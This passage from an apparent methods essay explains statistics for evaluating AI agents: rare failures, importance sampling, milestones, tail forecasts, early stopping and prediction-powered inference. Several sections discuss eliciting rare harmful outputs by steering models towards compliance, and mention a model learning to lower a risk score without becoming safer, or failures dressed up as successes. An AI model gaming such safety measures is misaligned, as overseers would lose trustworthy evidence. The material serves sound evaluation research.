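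Evaluators have to choose the tasks using results from older agents. If a new agent's ability is three units higher, it will pass about 95% of the 30 tasks, and the standard error will rise to 0.86 units just when the evaluator wants to measure the improvement. The 2- to 3.5-fold reductions reported for agent benchmarks may therefore not last as agents improve.

Dropping tasks that seem useless creates a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 15 Android Bench tasks on every attempt. If every other current agent also failed them, removing them would halve the cost without changing the ranking, but the smaller benchmark would not show when an agent first became able to solve them.

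A smaller task set can give nearly the same results as the full set for most agents but a very different result for a new one. In its March check, which was not designed to test this, METR removed the 15% of tasks that are public and recalculated every horizon. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in which the agent has to optimize machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of these, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

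An evaluator who uses a reduced set should therefore check it on agents whose results weren't used to choose it, preferably newer ones built differently. For each new kind of agent, the evaluator can also run a random sample of the dropped tasks and compare the results with the model's predictions. If the agent does much better or worse than predicted, the evaluator needs to run it on the full set.

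## Rare outcomes

Pooling across tasks doesn't help much when the outcome almost never happens on any of them. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in 1% of its runs. The other 99% of runs all look alike, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many deletions the evaluator has seen, not on how many runs. For n independent runs and an event with probability p, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is:

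**relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))**

The relative standard error of a rare event's estimated rate is about 1 / √(number of events), so it is about 20% with 25 events and 10% with 100. The expected number of events is n × p, where n is the number of runs and p is the true rate. Estimating a 1% rate with a relative standard error of 20% therefore takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.2²), or about 2,500 runs, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 250,000. For the 1% rate, a 95% interval of ±20% of the estimate takes about 9,500 runs.

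Comparisons between agents follow the same pattern. The formula for success rates given earlier produces these numbers for 80% power when one agent fails twice as often as the other:

| Failure rates | Runs per agent | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,000 | 24 and 47 |

The number of runs rises more than 200-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the number of failures hardly changes.

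### When nothing has happened

An evaluator who sees no failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 1,000 runs with no failures, for example, the upper limit is about 0.3%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

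An evaluator needs 3,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Many acceptable agents would not pass that test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs would pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and match the conditions in which people will use the agent. If the 3,000 runs cover only 30 tasks, and failure depends mostly on the kind of task, the evaluator effectively has 30 independent observations without a failure. Up to about 10% of similar tasks could still trigger the failure.

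### Miles without a death

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

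At the time, the most that any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. That is plainly right for deaths, since human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance. It is less clear for injuries. The national figures in the same article imply about 76 injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that a system matched human drivers.

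Ten years later, one fleet has come close to the RAND distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The difference is 47 crashes, which implies about 3 where about 50 were expected. A gap that large supports a firm conclusion even with so few events. If we take the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%.

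Less severe crashes give tighter estimates because there are more of them. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer injury crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies about 155 crashes where 860 were expected. The interval for that reduction is about 79% to 85%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

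The Atlanta data show how much the choice of event matters. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reports significant reductions in injury crashes and in crashes that set off an airbag. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and drivers no safer than average would have had none 30% of the time. Even a record of no serious crashes would therefore have been weak evidence that Waymo was safer.

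The question about deaths remains open. At the national rate, 220 million miles would produce about 2.4 deaths, and a record without any would still be compatible with a rate of 1.36 per 100 million, which is above the national rate. If the fleet does have fatal crashes, but at half the human rate, showing that its rate is lower takes about 2.4 billion miles for 80% power, or more than eleven years at the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports. The cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and more miles on those roads provide no evidence about others.

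### Nine successes among 153 people

Rare successes cause the same trouble as rare failures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of these, 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet only. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people (5.2%) completed it with the models, and five (6.6%) without.

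The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With five successes in the internet group, the language model group would have needed 13 to reach significance in the trial's one-sided test.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group give 90% power, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the 6.6% success rate seen in the internet group, they calculate 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). By the planning formula, detecting a doubling of the success rate would have taken about 320 people per group. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a tripling but provides little evidence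 about a doubling.

More frequent outcomes from the same people were more informative. In one of the three tasks, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, and the p-value was 0.059. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that partly pools the tasks. Its estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a ratio scale, this interval is about half as wide as the unpooled one. Without pooling, that precision would have required nearly four times as many participants. The pooled analysis assumes that help with common tasks predicts help with rare ones, and Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing the results.

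They also counted how far each person got in each task. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps. The ordinal model that accounts for this gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped.

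### Making the rare event common

When the evaluator controls the conditions, waiting for bad luck is unnecessary. In importance sampling, the evaluator makes the dangerous conditions more common and then gives each run a weight that undoes the change:

**weight = probability of the run under real conditions / probability under test conditions**

The estimated rate is the total weight of the runs in which the event happened, divided by the number of runs.

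Suppose a supplier collapses in 1% of simulated years, and the agent's shop goes bankrupt in 10% of those years and never otherwise. The bankruptcy rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain about one bankruptcy. The evaluator instead makes the supplier collapse in half of the runs. Now 1,000 runs contain about 50 bankruptcies, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. With n runs, the squared relative standard error falls from 999/n to 19/n, so the evaluator needs about a fiftieth of the runs for the same precision.

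The method works badly when the evaluator guesses wrong about what causes the failure. Suppose the shop also goes bankrupt in 0.1% of the years in which the supplier survives, which brings the true rate to about 0.2%. Each of these bankruptcies has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, about a hundred times the weight of a bankruptcy that follows a supplier collapse. About 61% of 1,000-run evaluations would contain none of them and give about half the true rate. The rest would usually give too high a rate. If the evaluator had made the supplier collapse in every run, no number of runs would reveal the second cause. Importance sampling requires every real path to the event to be possible in the test.

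Long runs make the weights unstable because the ratios for successive decisions multiply. If an agent takes some action with probability 0.5 and the test version takes it with probability 0.6, one such decision barely reduces the effective sample size, but 100 independent ones reduce it to about a sixtieth of the number of runs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models that rarely give harmful answers. The researchers sample from a version of the same model whose internal activations are shifted towards compliance. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can let this version write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over, or mix the two models' probabilities. They report that this matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

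Such a method is needed because a single answer per request can miss rare harmful ones. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most probable tokens, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. The method's accuracy is harder to check at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers per request, which produces about one harmful answer when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and they left out requests for which the sample contained none. They tested only single answers from models whose parameters they could access. They describe an extension to conversations with several turns, where the multiplying weights would be a greater problem, but did not test it.

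### Splitting a success into stages

An evaluator can also split a rare event into more common stages. Suppose an agent must pass three stages and has a 10% chance at each, so it completes the task on average once in 1,000 runs. The evaluator tests each stage n times, starting the later ones from saved states, and multiplies the three observed rates. The relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances. Each stage contributes 0.9 / (0.1 × n) = 9/n, so the total is 27/n, compared with 999/n for n complete runs.

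Reaching a relative standard error of 20% this way takes 675 attempts at each stage instead of about 25,000 complete runs. If each stage takes a third of the work of a complete run, the total work falls by a factor of 37.

The calculation assumes that the chance of passing a stage doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. But an agent that reaches the second stage with tidy notes may be more likely to pass than one that arrives with a half-broken program. So the evaluator should start the second stage from a random sample of the states the agent itself reached. If only ten runs reached the second stage, the continuations form ten groups, and the formula understates the uncertainty because it treats every continuation as independent.

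Recent work applies the idea inside a single answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. All the text comes from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe version. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations, because text is discrete and hard to change in small steps.

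### Milestones and expert help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a version of splitting for evaluating dangerous capabilities. In their milestone method, the evaluator lists the steps of a task in order, starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. If the agent never passes some step, they use the expert best-of-N method, in which the agent proposes N next actions and an expert picks one that makes progress.

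Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method and expert best-of-N both reduce variance but introduce bias. The milestone method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N greatly underestimated them on every task they tried.

Milestone estimates leave out successes that take another route. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of three planned steps, but also a 1% chance of finishing the task without the second step. Multiplying the step rates gives an estimate of 0.1%, while the true rate is about 1.1%. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The estimate can also be wrong when agents do steps in a different order or recover later from a step they failed.

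Expert best-of-N converts the expert's help into a probability incorrectly. The evaluator sorts the proposed actions by how probable the model finds them, and the expert takes the first useful one. If that action is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i × (i + 1)), so the factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. An agent whose first proposal is always right loses half of its estimated success rate at every step, which leaves an estimate of 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. Importance sampling would use the ratio of the probabilities of choosing the action with and without the expert's help, and the list position is a poor substitute for that ratio. Højmark and colleagues call the re-weighting factor "inherently flawed". In a test for dangerous capabilities, an underestimate is more harmful than an overestimate.

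In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the milestones are equally hard, the forty failures can be pooled, and the chance of success at each milestone is at most 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000.

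How reassuring this is depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, the record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts, because the four successes it needs don't have to be consecutive. Both figures depend on the assumptions that the agent can't skip a milestone and that it never does better in use than it did from the prepared states. Højmark and colleagues found the first assumption unrealistic for many tasks, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check the second.

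### Extrapolating from near misses

A run that doesn't fail may still come close. Suppose no shop goes bankrupt in 1,000 simulated years, and the evaluator records the lowest cash balance in each year. It falls below $3,000 in 10% of years, below $2,000 in 1% and below $1,000 in 0.1%. Each $1,000 drop in the threshold makes the event ten times rarer, so extending the trend suggests that the balance reaches zero in 1 year out of 10,000. The rule of three alone would give only an upper limit of 0.3%.

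The extrapolation is accurate only if the line still holds for the rarest outcomes. If suppliers refuse credit to shops with less than $1,000, and half of those shops then collapse, the true collapse rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the forecast. A thousand runs would contain about one such shop, too few to show that the line no longer holds.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this approach to predict failures among many more requests than a developer can test. For each test request they measure p, the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

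**log(share of requests scoring above s) = a × s + b**

Extending the line from 1,000 requests to 100,000 gives a forecast of the highest score in the larger set and of the share of requests above any chosen threshold, even one that no test request reached.

The tested forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict outcomes for up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts of how many requests would pass a threshold were off by a factor of about 6 to 7 on average.

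The method works only if the tail stays straight well beyond the data and the test requests include the kinds that will cause the worst failures. The second condition is hard to meet with small samples. If 1 request in 1,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line describes only the ordinary requests. A later set of 2,050 has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

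Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked that example to illustrate a large error, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly when extended to only about eight times as many prompts. Jones and colleagues generated their requests for each substance from a single instruction, which probably made the requests more alike than real prompts and easier to forecast.

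Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts, but on an easier test. They reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then used a random 30% of the wordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. They were extrapolating by a factor of only 2.3, and if they split the wordings individually, nearly every request appeared in both parts. Their data also show how much a test set can miss, since one rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

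Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. However, the model could learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and the score measured only whether its answer began with the password, so they also sampled 8,064 longer answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those cases the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. If those answers were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.04% on the trained model's leak rate for prompts of that kind.

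## Truncated runs and learned value estimates

An evaluator can also save time and money by stopping runs before they end. Value estimates, which predict the final outcome from the current state, served only to subtract luck in the poker corrections described earlier. With truncation, the evaluator stops the run and uses the estimate in place of whatever would have followed:

**truncated score = results so far + predicted results for the rest of the run**

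If a shop has earned $3,400 by the end of June and the estimate for July to December is $2,800, its truncated score is $6,200.

When a task ends in success or failure, there are no results before the end, so the score of a truncated run is entirely a prediction. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the exact value in this case as the probability of success given everything that has happened in the run so far. In principle, an evaluator could measure it by restarting the same agent from that point many times and counting the successes. The exact value falls after a harmful action and rises after a useful discovery.

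### What an early stop gains and loses

The law of total variance splits the luck in an outcome into the part before the stop and the part after it:

**variance of the outcome = variance of the exact value + average variance still to come after the stop**

An exact value estimate removes the variance that arises after the cutoff. Suppose half of the shop's variance arises in each half of the year. Scores from runs truncated at the end of June then have a variance of 2,000,000 instead of 4,000,000, so the evaluator needs 32 runs per agent instead of 63. Each run is also half as long, so the total falls from 63 simulated years per agent to 16.

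The value estimate has to be exact for the agent being evaluated. Suppose A earns $500 more than B in each half of the year, but the evaluator's value estimate comes from records of other agents and predicts the same second-half earnings for both. The estimated gap from truncated runs then averages $500, half of A's true lead of $1,000. Detecting that gap takes 126 half-years per agent, or 63 years of trading, so truncating the runs saves nothing.

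Adding runs doesn't reduce this bias. The table below shows the typical error of the estimated gap, √(standard error² + bias²), for three budgets. It assumes that luck is spread evenly and independently over the year and that the estimate is biased toward A by $20 for each month it predicts.

| Simulated years per agent | Stop after 3 months | Stop after 6 months | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $364 | $644 | $1,265 |
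| 63 | $201 | $215 | $356 |
| 1,000 | $181 | $128 | $89 |

With five years of trading per agent, the error from luck is so large that a bias of $180 hardly matters, so 20 short runs are better than five complete ones. With 1,000 years, the bias is the main source of error, so complete runs are best.

### Returns and temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its results, involves the same choice. A return is the total reward from some point in a run onwards. A Monte Carlo return adds up the actual rewards until the run ends, so it has no bias but contains all the luck. An n-step return adds up the rewards for the next n steps and then adds a value estimate for the state reached. The truncated score is therefore an n-step return calculated from the start of the run. A smaller n lets in less luck but relies more on the estimate. (Many algorithms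 also give later rewards less weight.)

Temporal-difference learning uses such returns to improve the value estimates themselves. In its one-step form, the update is:

**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + estimate for the next state − old estimate)**

Suppose the estimate on 1 July is that the shop will earn another $2,800 by the end of the year. It earns $500 in July, and the estimate on 1 August is $2,700. The one-step return is the sum of these two amounts, $3,200, which is $400 more than the July estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm raises the July estimate by $40, to $2,840. It can make this update without waiting for the year's final earnings, but any error in the August estimate carries over into the July one.

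In many agent tasks, the only reward comes at the end, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In these tasks, an n-step return that stops before the end contains no reward, only the learned value estimate.

Leaving out the estimate also introduces bias, because it treats the time limit as the true end of the run. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) cites earlier research showing this. For example, if an evaluator ends a shop's run in November and counts its unsold stock as worthless, an agent that has stocked up for Christmas will look worse than one that hasn't.

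### Stopping benchmark runs early

In *EarlyEval*, Shi and colleagues apply truncation to agent benchmarks. They collected more than 21,000 finished runs on three benchmarks and labelled every possible beginning of each run with the run's final outcome. They then trained two classifiers built from decision trees on this data, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The inputs include counts of the agent's actions, errors and test results, a numerical summary of the text, and the overlap with the reference solution if the benchmark publishes one.

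While a new agent works, both classifiers score its run after every step. If either classifier's probability reaches a threshold, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted outcome. Otherwise the run finishes and gets its true score. In one example, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps testing a fix that already worked.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on each agent in turn, after training it on runs from all the others. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 models in one harness and a threshold of 0.95, the method stopped 34.8% of runs and predicted 95.0% of those correctly. It saved 26.0% of the steps and 32.7% of the input tokens. The models' scores moved up or down by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.991. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63.4% of the steps but moved scores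 by 4.1 points.

The wrong predictions partly cancel. False successes add about 1.2 points to the average score and false failures subtract about 0.5, which is close to the average rise of 0.8 points that Shi and colleagues report. Comparisons between models are still affected, because scores did not all change by the same amount. The top three models all lost points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost the most, 1.4, so its lead over the average model shrank by 2.2 points. Classifiers trained on other, mostly weaker agents would be expected to have this effect, but three models are too few to establish it.

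The high rank correlation doesn't show that the method can detect small gains, because models with very different scores keep their order even when those scores move by a point or two. Three of the 16 models still changed places. A developer trying to detect a 2-point gain with nine passes per agent has a standard error of about 0.7 points on the difference. Using the saved steps for more passes would lower it to about 0.6, a small benefit compared with a bias of 1 or 2 points. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for frequent tests during development and complete runs for published scores.

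Results were weaker on the other two benchmarks, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (tasks with many tools). For TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues removed from the training data every run that used the same model or harness as the tested agent.

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Average change in score | Success predictions correct | Failure predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 93.9% | 96.7% |
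| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 25.4% | 2.1 points | 82.7% | 89.4% |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar harness | 17.7% | 2.0 points | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 0.9 points | none made | 96.6% |

The lack of published reference solutions for these two benchmarks probably explains little of the difference, since accuracy on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 95.0% to 93.9% without its reference solutions. Shi and colleagues chose each benchmark's threshold based on how far scores moved in these same runs, so the changes could be somewhat larger for new agents.

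### Two equal agents, five points apart

Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs, and the evaluator stops every run early and predicts whether it would have succeeded. The predictions for agent A are always right. For agent B, the evaluator correctly predicts every success but also predicts success for 10% of the failures, perhaps because B tidies up its code and writes a confident summary whether or not the repair works. Half of B's runs would fail, so these errors add 0.5 × 10% = 5 percentage points to its score, giving B 55% compared with 50% for A.

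More runs make this mistake more likely to produce a statistically significant result. With about 1,560 runs per agent, two equally good agents have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. With 10,000, the false gap is about seven standard errors, so a significant result is practically certain.

Picking the version with the highest truncated score makes the problem worse, because it favours versions whose failures look like successes. Unlike ordinary luck, this advantage would persist in a confirmation sample scored with the same predictor.

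### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can be accurate while using little information from the run it is scoring. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. The paper measures predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A predictor that knows only the two tasks' failure rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but 0.5 among runs of the same task.

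They then tested *EarlyEval*'s features on 67,074 runs of a single model on SWE-rebench, another collection of software repairs. Across tasks, AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had taken a step. Within tasks, it stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run. The agent and benchmark were different and the classifiers had no training runs on the tested tasks, so this wasn't a repeat of the original test. But the results suggest that much of the classifiers' accuracy can come from recognising hard tasks.

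If the prediction reflects only how other agents did on a task, stopping a run early gives the new agent their result instead of its own, which is a serious weakness in an evaluation. The problem is worst when an agent can do something new. If it is about to solve a task that every earlier agent failed, the evaluation may stop the run early and record a failure.

The newest agents may also be the hardest to predict. On a benchmark with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Waiting for more turns improves prediction for some agents. For three Llama models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

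An evaluator who tests a predictor on old runs should cut them off at fixed steps, not at a fraction of their length. A run's total length is unknown while it is still going, so a cutoff at 25% gives the predictor information about the length that it wouldn't have in a live run. For one published predictor, stopping at 25% of the run gave a within-task AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for a fixed step at about the same depth.

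Gill and colleagues get better predictions by using finished runs of the same task. Their model, Precog-RM, converts each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then converts the whole run so far into a single point. Training moves the points for successful and failed runs of the same task apart. For a new task, the model computes an average success point and an average failure point from a few finished runs, then predicts a new run's outcome by which average is closer.

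On complete runs, within-task AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95, but Gill and colleagues tested only tasks that a model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. On unfinished runs with a threshold of 0.9, the method stopped 45% of customer-service runs, saved 20% of the steps, and made correct predictions 84% of the time. For function-calling runs, the figures were 37%, 16% and 90%. Predictions made with at least 90% confidence should be right at least 90% of the time, so an evaluator couldn't rely on these probabilities as stated. On a medical benchmark, predictions from unfinished runs were near chance.

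### Unfamiliar agents and late collapses

Precog-RM generalized fairly well to new models. When it was trained on data from two models and tested on a third, its AUROC on complete runs averaged about 0.84, compared with about 0.86 for models in the training data. But on benchmarks outside the training data, it did no better than an untrained version.

A stopping threshold can also fail when the tasks change. In *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), small language models read an agent's last three steps at regular intervals and stop runs that seem likely to fail. Liang and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration sample. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the method stopped 1.0% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% of those on part of SWE-bench Pro.

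Liang and colleagues propose *StopLoss* to save money when agents are in use, not to score them. If an evaluator counted every stopped run as a failure, Luna's score would fall from 72.0% to 71.3% on Verified and from 67.6% to 48.8% on Pro. Luna would lose about 28% of its successes on Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 8.4%, so the comparison between the two models would also be wrong. On Verified, the method stopped none of Sonnet's 99 failing runs.

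A larger model can predict failures better, but running it may cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of Sonnet's failures on Verified, yet using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

Some failures leave no early sign. The earlier shopkeeper has a 20% chance of ending the year with nothing and otherwise earns $10,000 on average, for a true mean of $8,000. Suppose the collapses all come after June, and the agents in the training data collapsed only 5% of the time. The June estimate for a healthy shop will then be $9,500, which is $1,500 too high. Better measurements in June won't help if the shops that are going to collapse look like the rest. In *MerchantBench*, Kimi K2.6 gave up on its shop on day 104, so a run stopped on day 90 would have missed that decision. An exact estimate would include the average risk of such a collapse, but the evaluator can learn this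 agent's risk only by letting some of its runs continue.

### Finishing a random subset

Prediction-powered inference uses those finished runs to correct the predictions for the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of predictions with a small set of true outcomes. For truncated runs, their formulas become:

**corrected average = average prediction for stopped runs + average of (outcome − prediction) for finished runs**

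**variance = variance of predictions / number stopped + variance of prediction errors / number finished**

Agent B's true success rate is 50%. The evaluator stops 500 runs early and predicts their outcomes, and lets another 100 finish while recording what the prediction would have been for each. The 500 predictions average 55%. Of the 100 finished runs, 55 had a prediction of success and 50 succeeded, so the average error is −5 points and the corrected score is 50%. (Real samples would scatter around these averages.) The variance of the corrected score is 0.2475 / 500 + 0.0475 / 100 = 0.00097, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The 100 finished runs alone would have given a standard error of 5.0 points, and reaching 3.1 points with only finished runs would take about 258.

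The evaluator must choose at random which runs to finish. Raghu and colleagues point out that stopping a run because it seems likely to fail violates the usual assumption that stopping is unrelated to the outcome. *EarlyEval* finishes only the runs it couldn't predict, so they are little help in estimating its errors on the runs it stops. An evaluator could instead finish a random fifth of the runs that *EarlyEval* would have stopped. In one pass through SWE-bench Verified, that is about 35 runs, and a correction based on them would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than the typical 1.1-point shift. Over nine passes, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, and the evaluator would still save about 21% of the steps.

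The simple formula gives the predictions full weight, which can make a poor predictor worse than none. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies them by an adjustable weight, like the coefficient of a control variate. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance at the best weight, for n finished and N stopped runs:

**variance = outcome variance / n × (1 − correlation² × N / (n + N))**

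When stopped runs are plentiful and cost almost nothing, the number of finished runs needed is multiplied by about 1 − correlation², as with a control variate. When stopped runs have a significant cost, the method saves money only if the share of variance explained by the prediction is larger than the share of a complete run's cost spent before the stop. The table assumes the best weight and the best split between stopped and finished runs.

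| Share of the run before the stop | Variance explained | Runs started for each one finished | Cost, compared with complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 2 | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 3 | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 6 | 50% |

If luck is spread evenly over the year, even an exact estimate at the end of June explains only half the variance, so the corrected method saves no simulated time. The fall from 63 simulated years to 16 came entirely from trusting the estimate without correcting it. If a forecast after a tenth of the year explained 80% of the variance, the evaluator could start 126 shops per agent and run only 21 of them to the end of the year. That would be as precise as 63 complete years and would take 31.5 simulated years.

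The evaluator has to make the correction separately for each agent because the errors can differ between agents, as they do for A and B in the example. When two agents share tasks or seeds, the correlation in the formula is between the difference in their outcomes and the difference in their predicted outcomes. Chen and colleagues note that this can be very different from the correlation for either agent alone. A predictor based only on task difficulty may predict both agents' results well, but it predicts no difference between them, so it adds nothing to a paired comparison.

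A small subset of finished runs can also contain no prediction errors, even when some predictions are wrong. If 5% of predictions are wrong and 20 runs finish, there is a 36% chance that all 20 predictions are correct. The estimated error variance is then zero, and the interval is too narrow. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that estimating the best weight from a few finished runs adds further noise.

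Prediction-powered inference also doesn't shorten the wait. Real shops in the finished subset would still have to run for a year before their profits were known. Until then, the evaluator has only uncorrected predictions, or a correction measured on earlier agents, for which the prediction errors may have been different.

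## Short-run measures that stand in for long-run outcomes

A surrogate is an early measure that an evaluator uses in place of a later outcome. The predicted outcome of an unfinished run is one example. Surrogates are also common outside AI. Doctors testing AIDS treatments measure the amount of virus in the blood long before they can compare death rates, and streaming companies judge a new feature by a few weeks of viewing instead of years of subscriptions. A good surrogate shortens the wait for results, which finishing a random subset of runs can't do.

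### Surrogates and correlated measures

A measure can be strongly correlated with an outcome and still be a poor surrogate. Suppose an AI agent answers support questions for a subscription service. The service wants to know how many customers stay for a year, but to get an answer sooner, it asks them after a week whether they are satisfied. Half the customers are patient, and of these 80% say they are satisfied and 90% stay for the year. Of the impatient half, 40% say they are satisfied and 50% stay. Assume that satisfaction has no effect on whether anyone stays. Even so, 77% of satisfied customers stay, compared with 60% of dissatisfied ones. A new agent that satisfied more of the impatient customers would raise the satisfaction score without increasing the number who stay.

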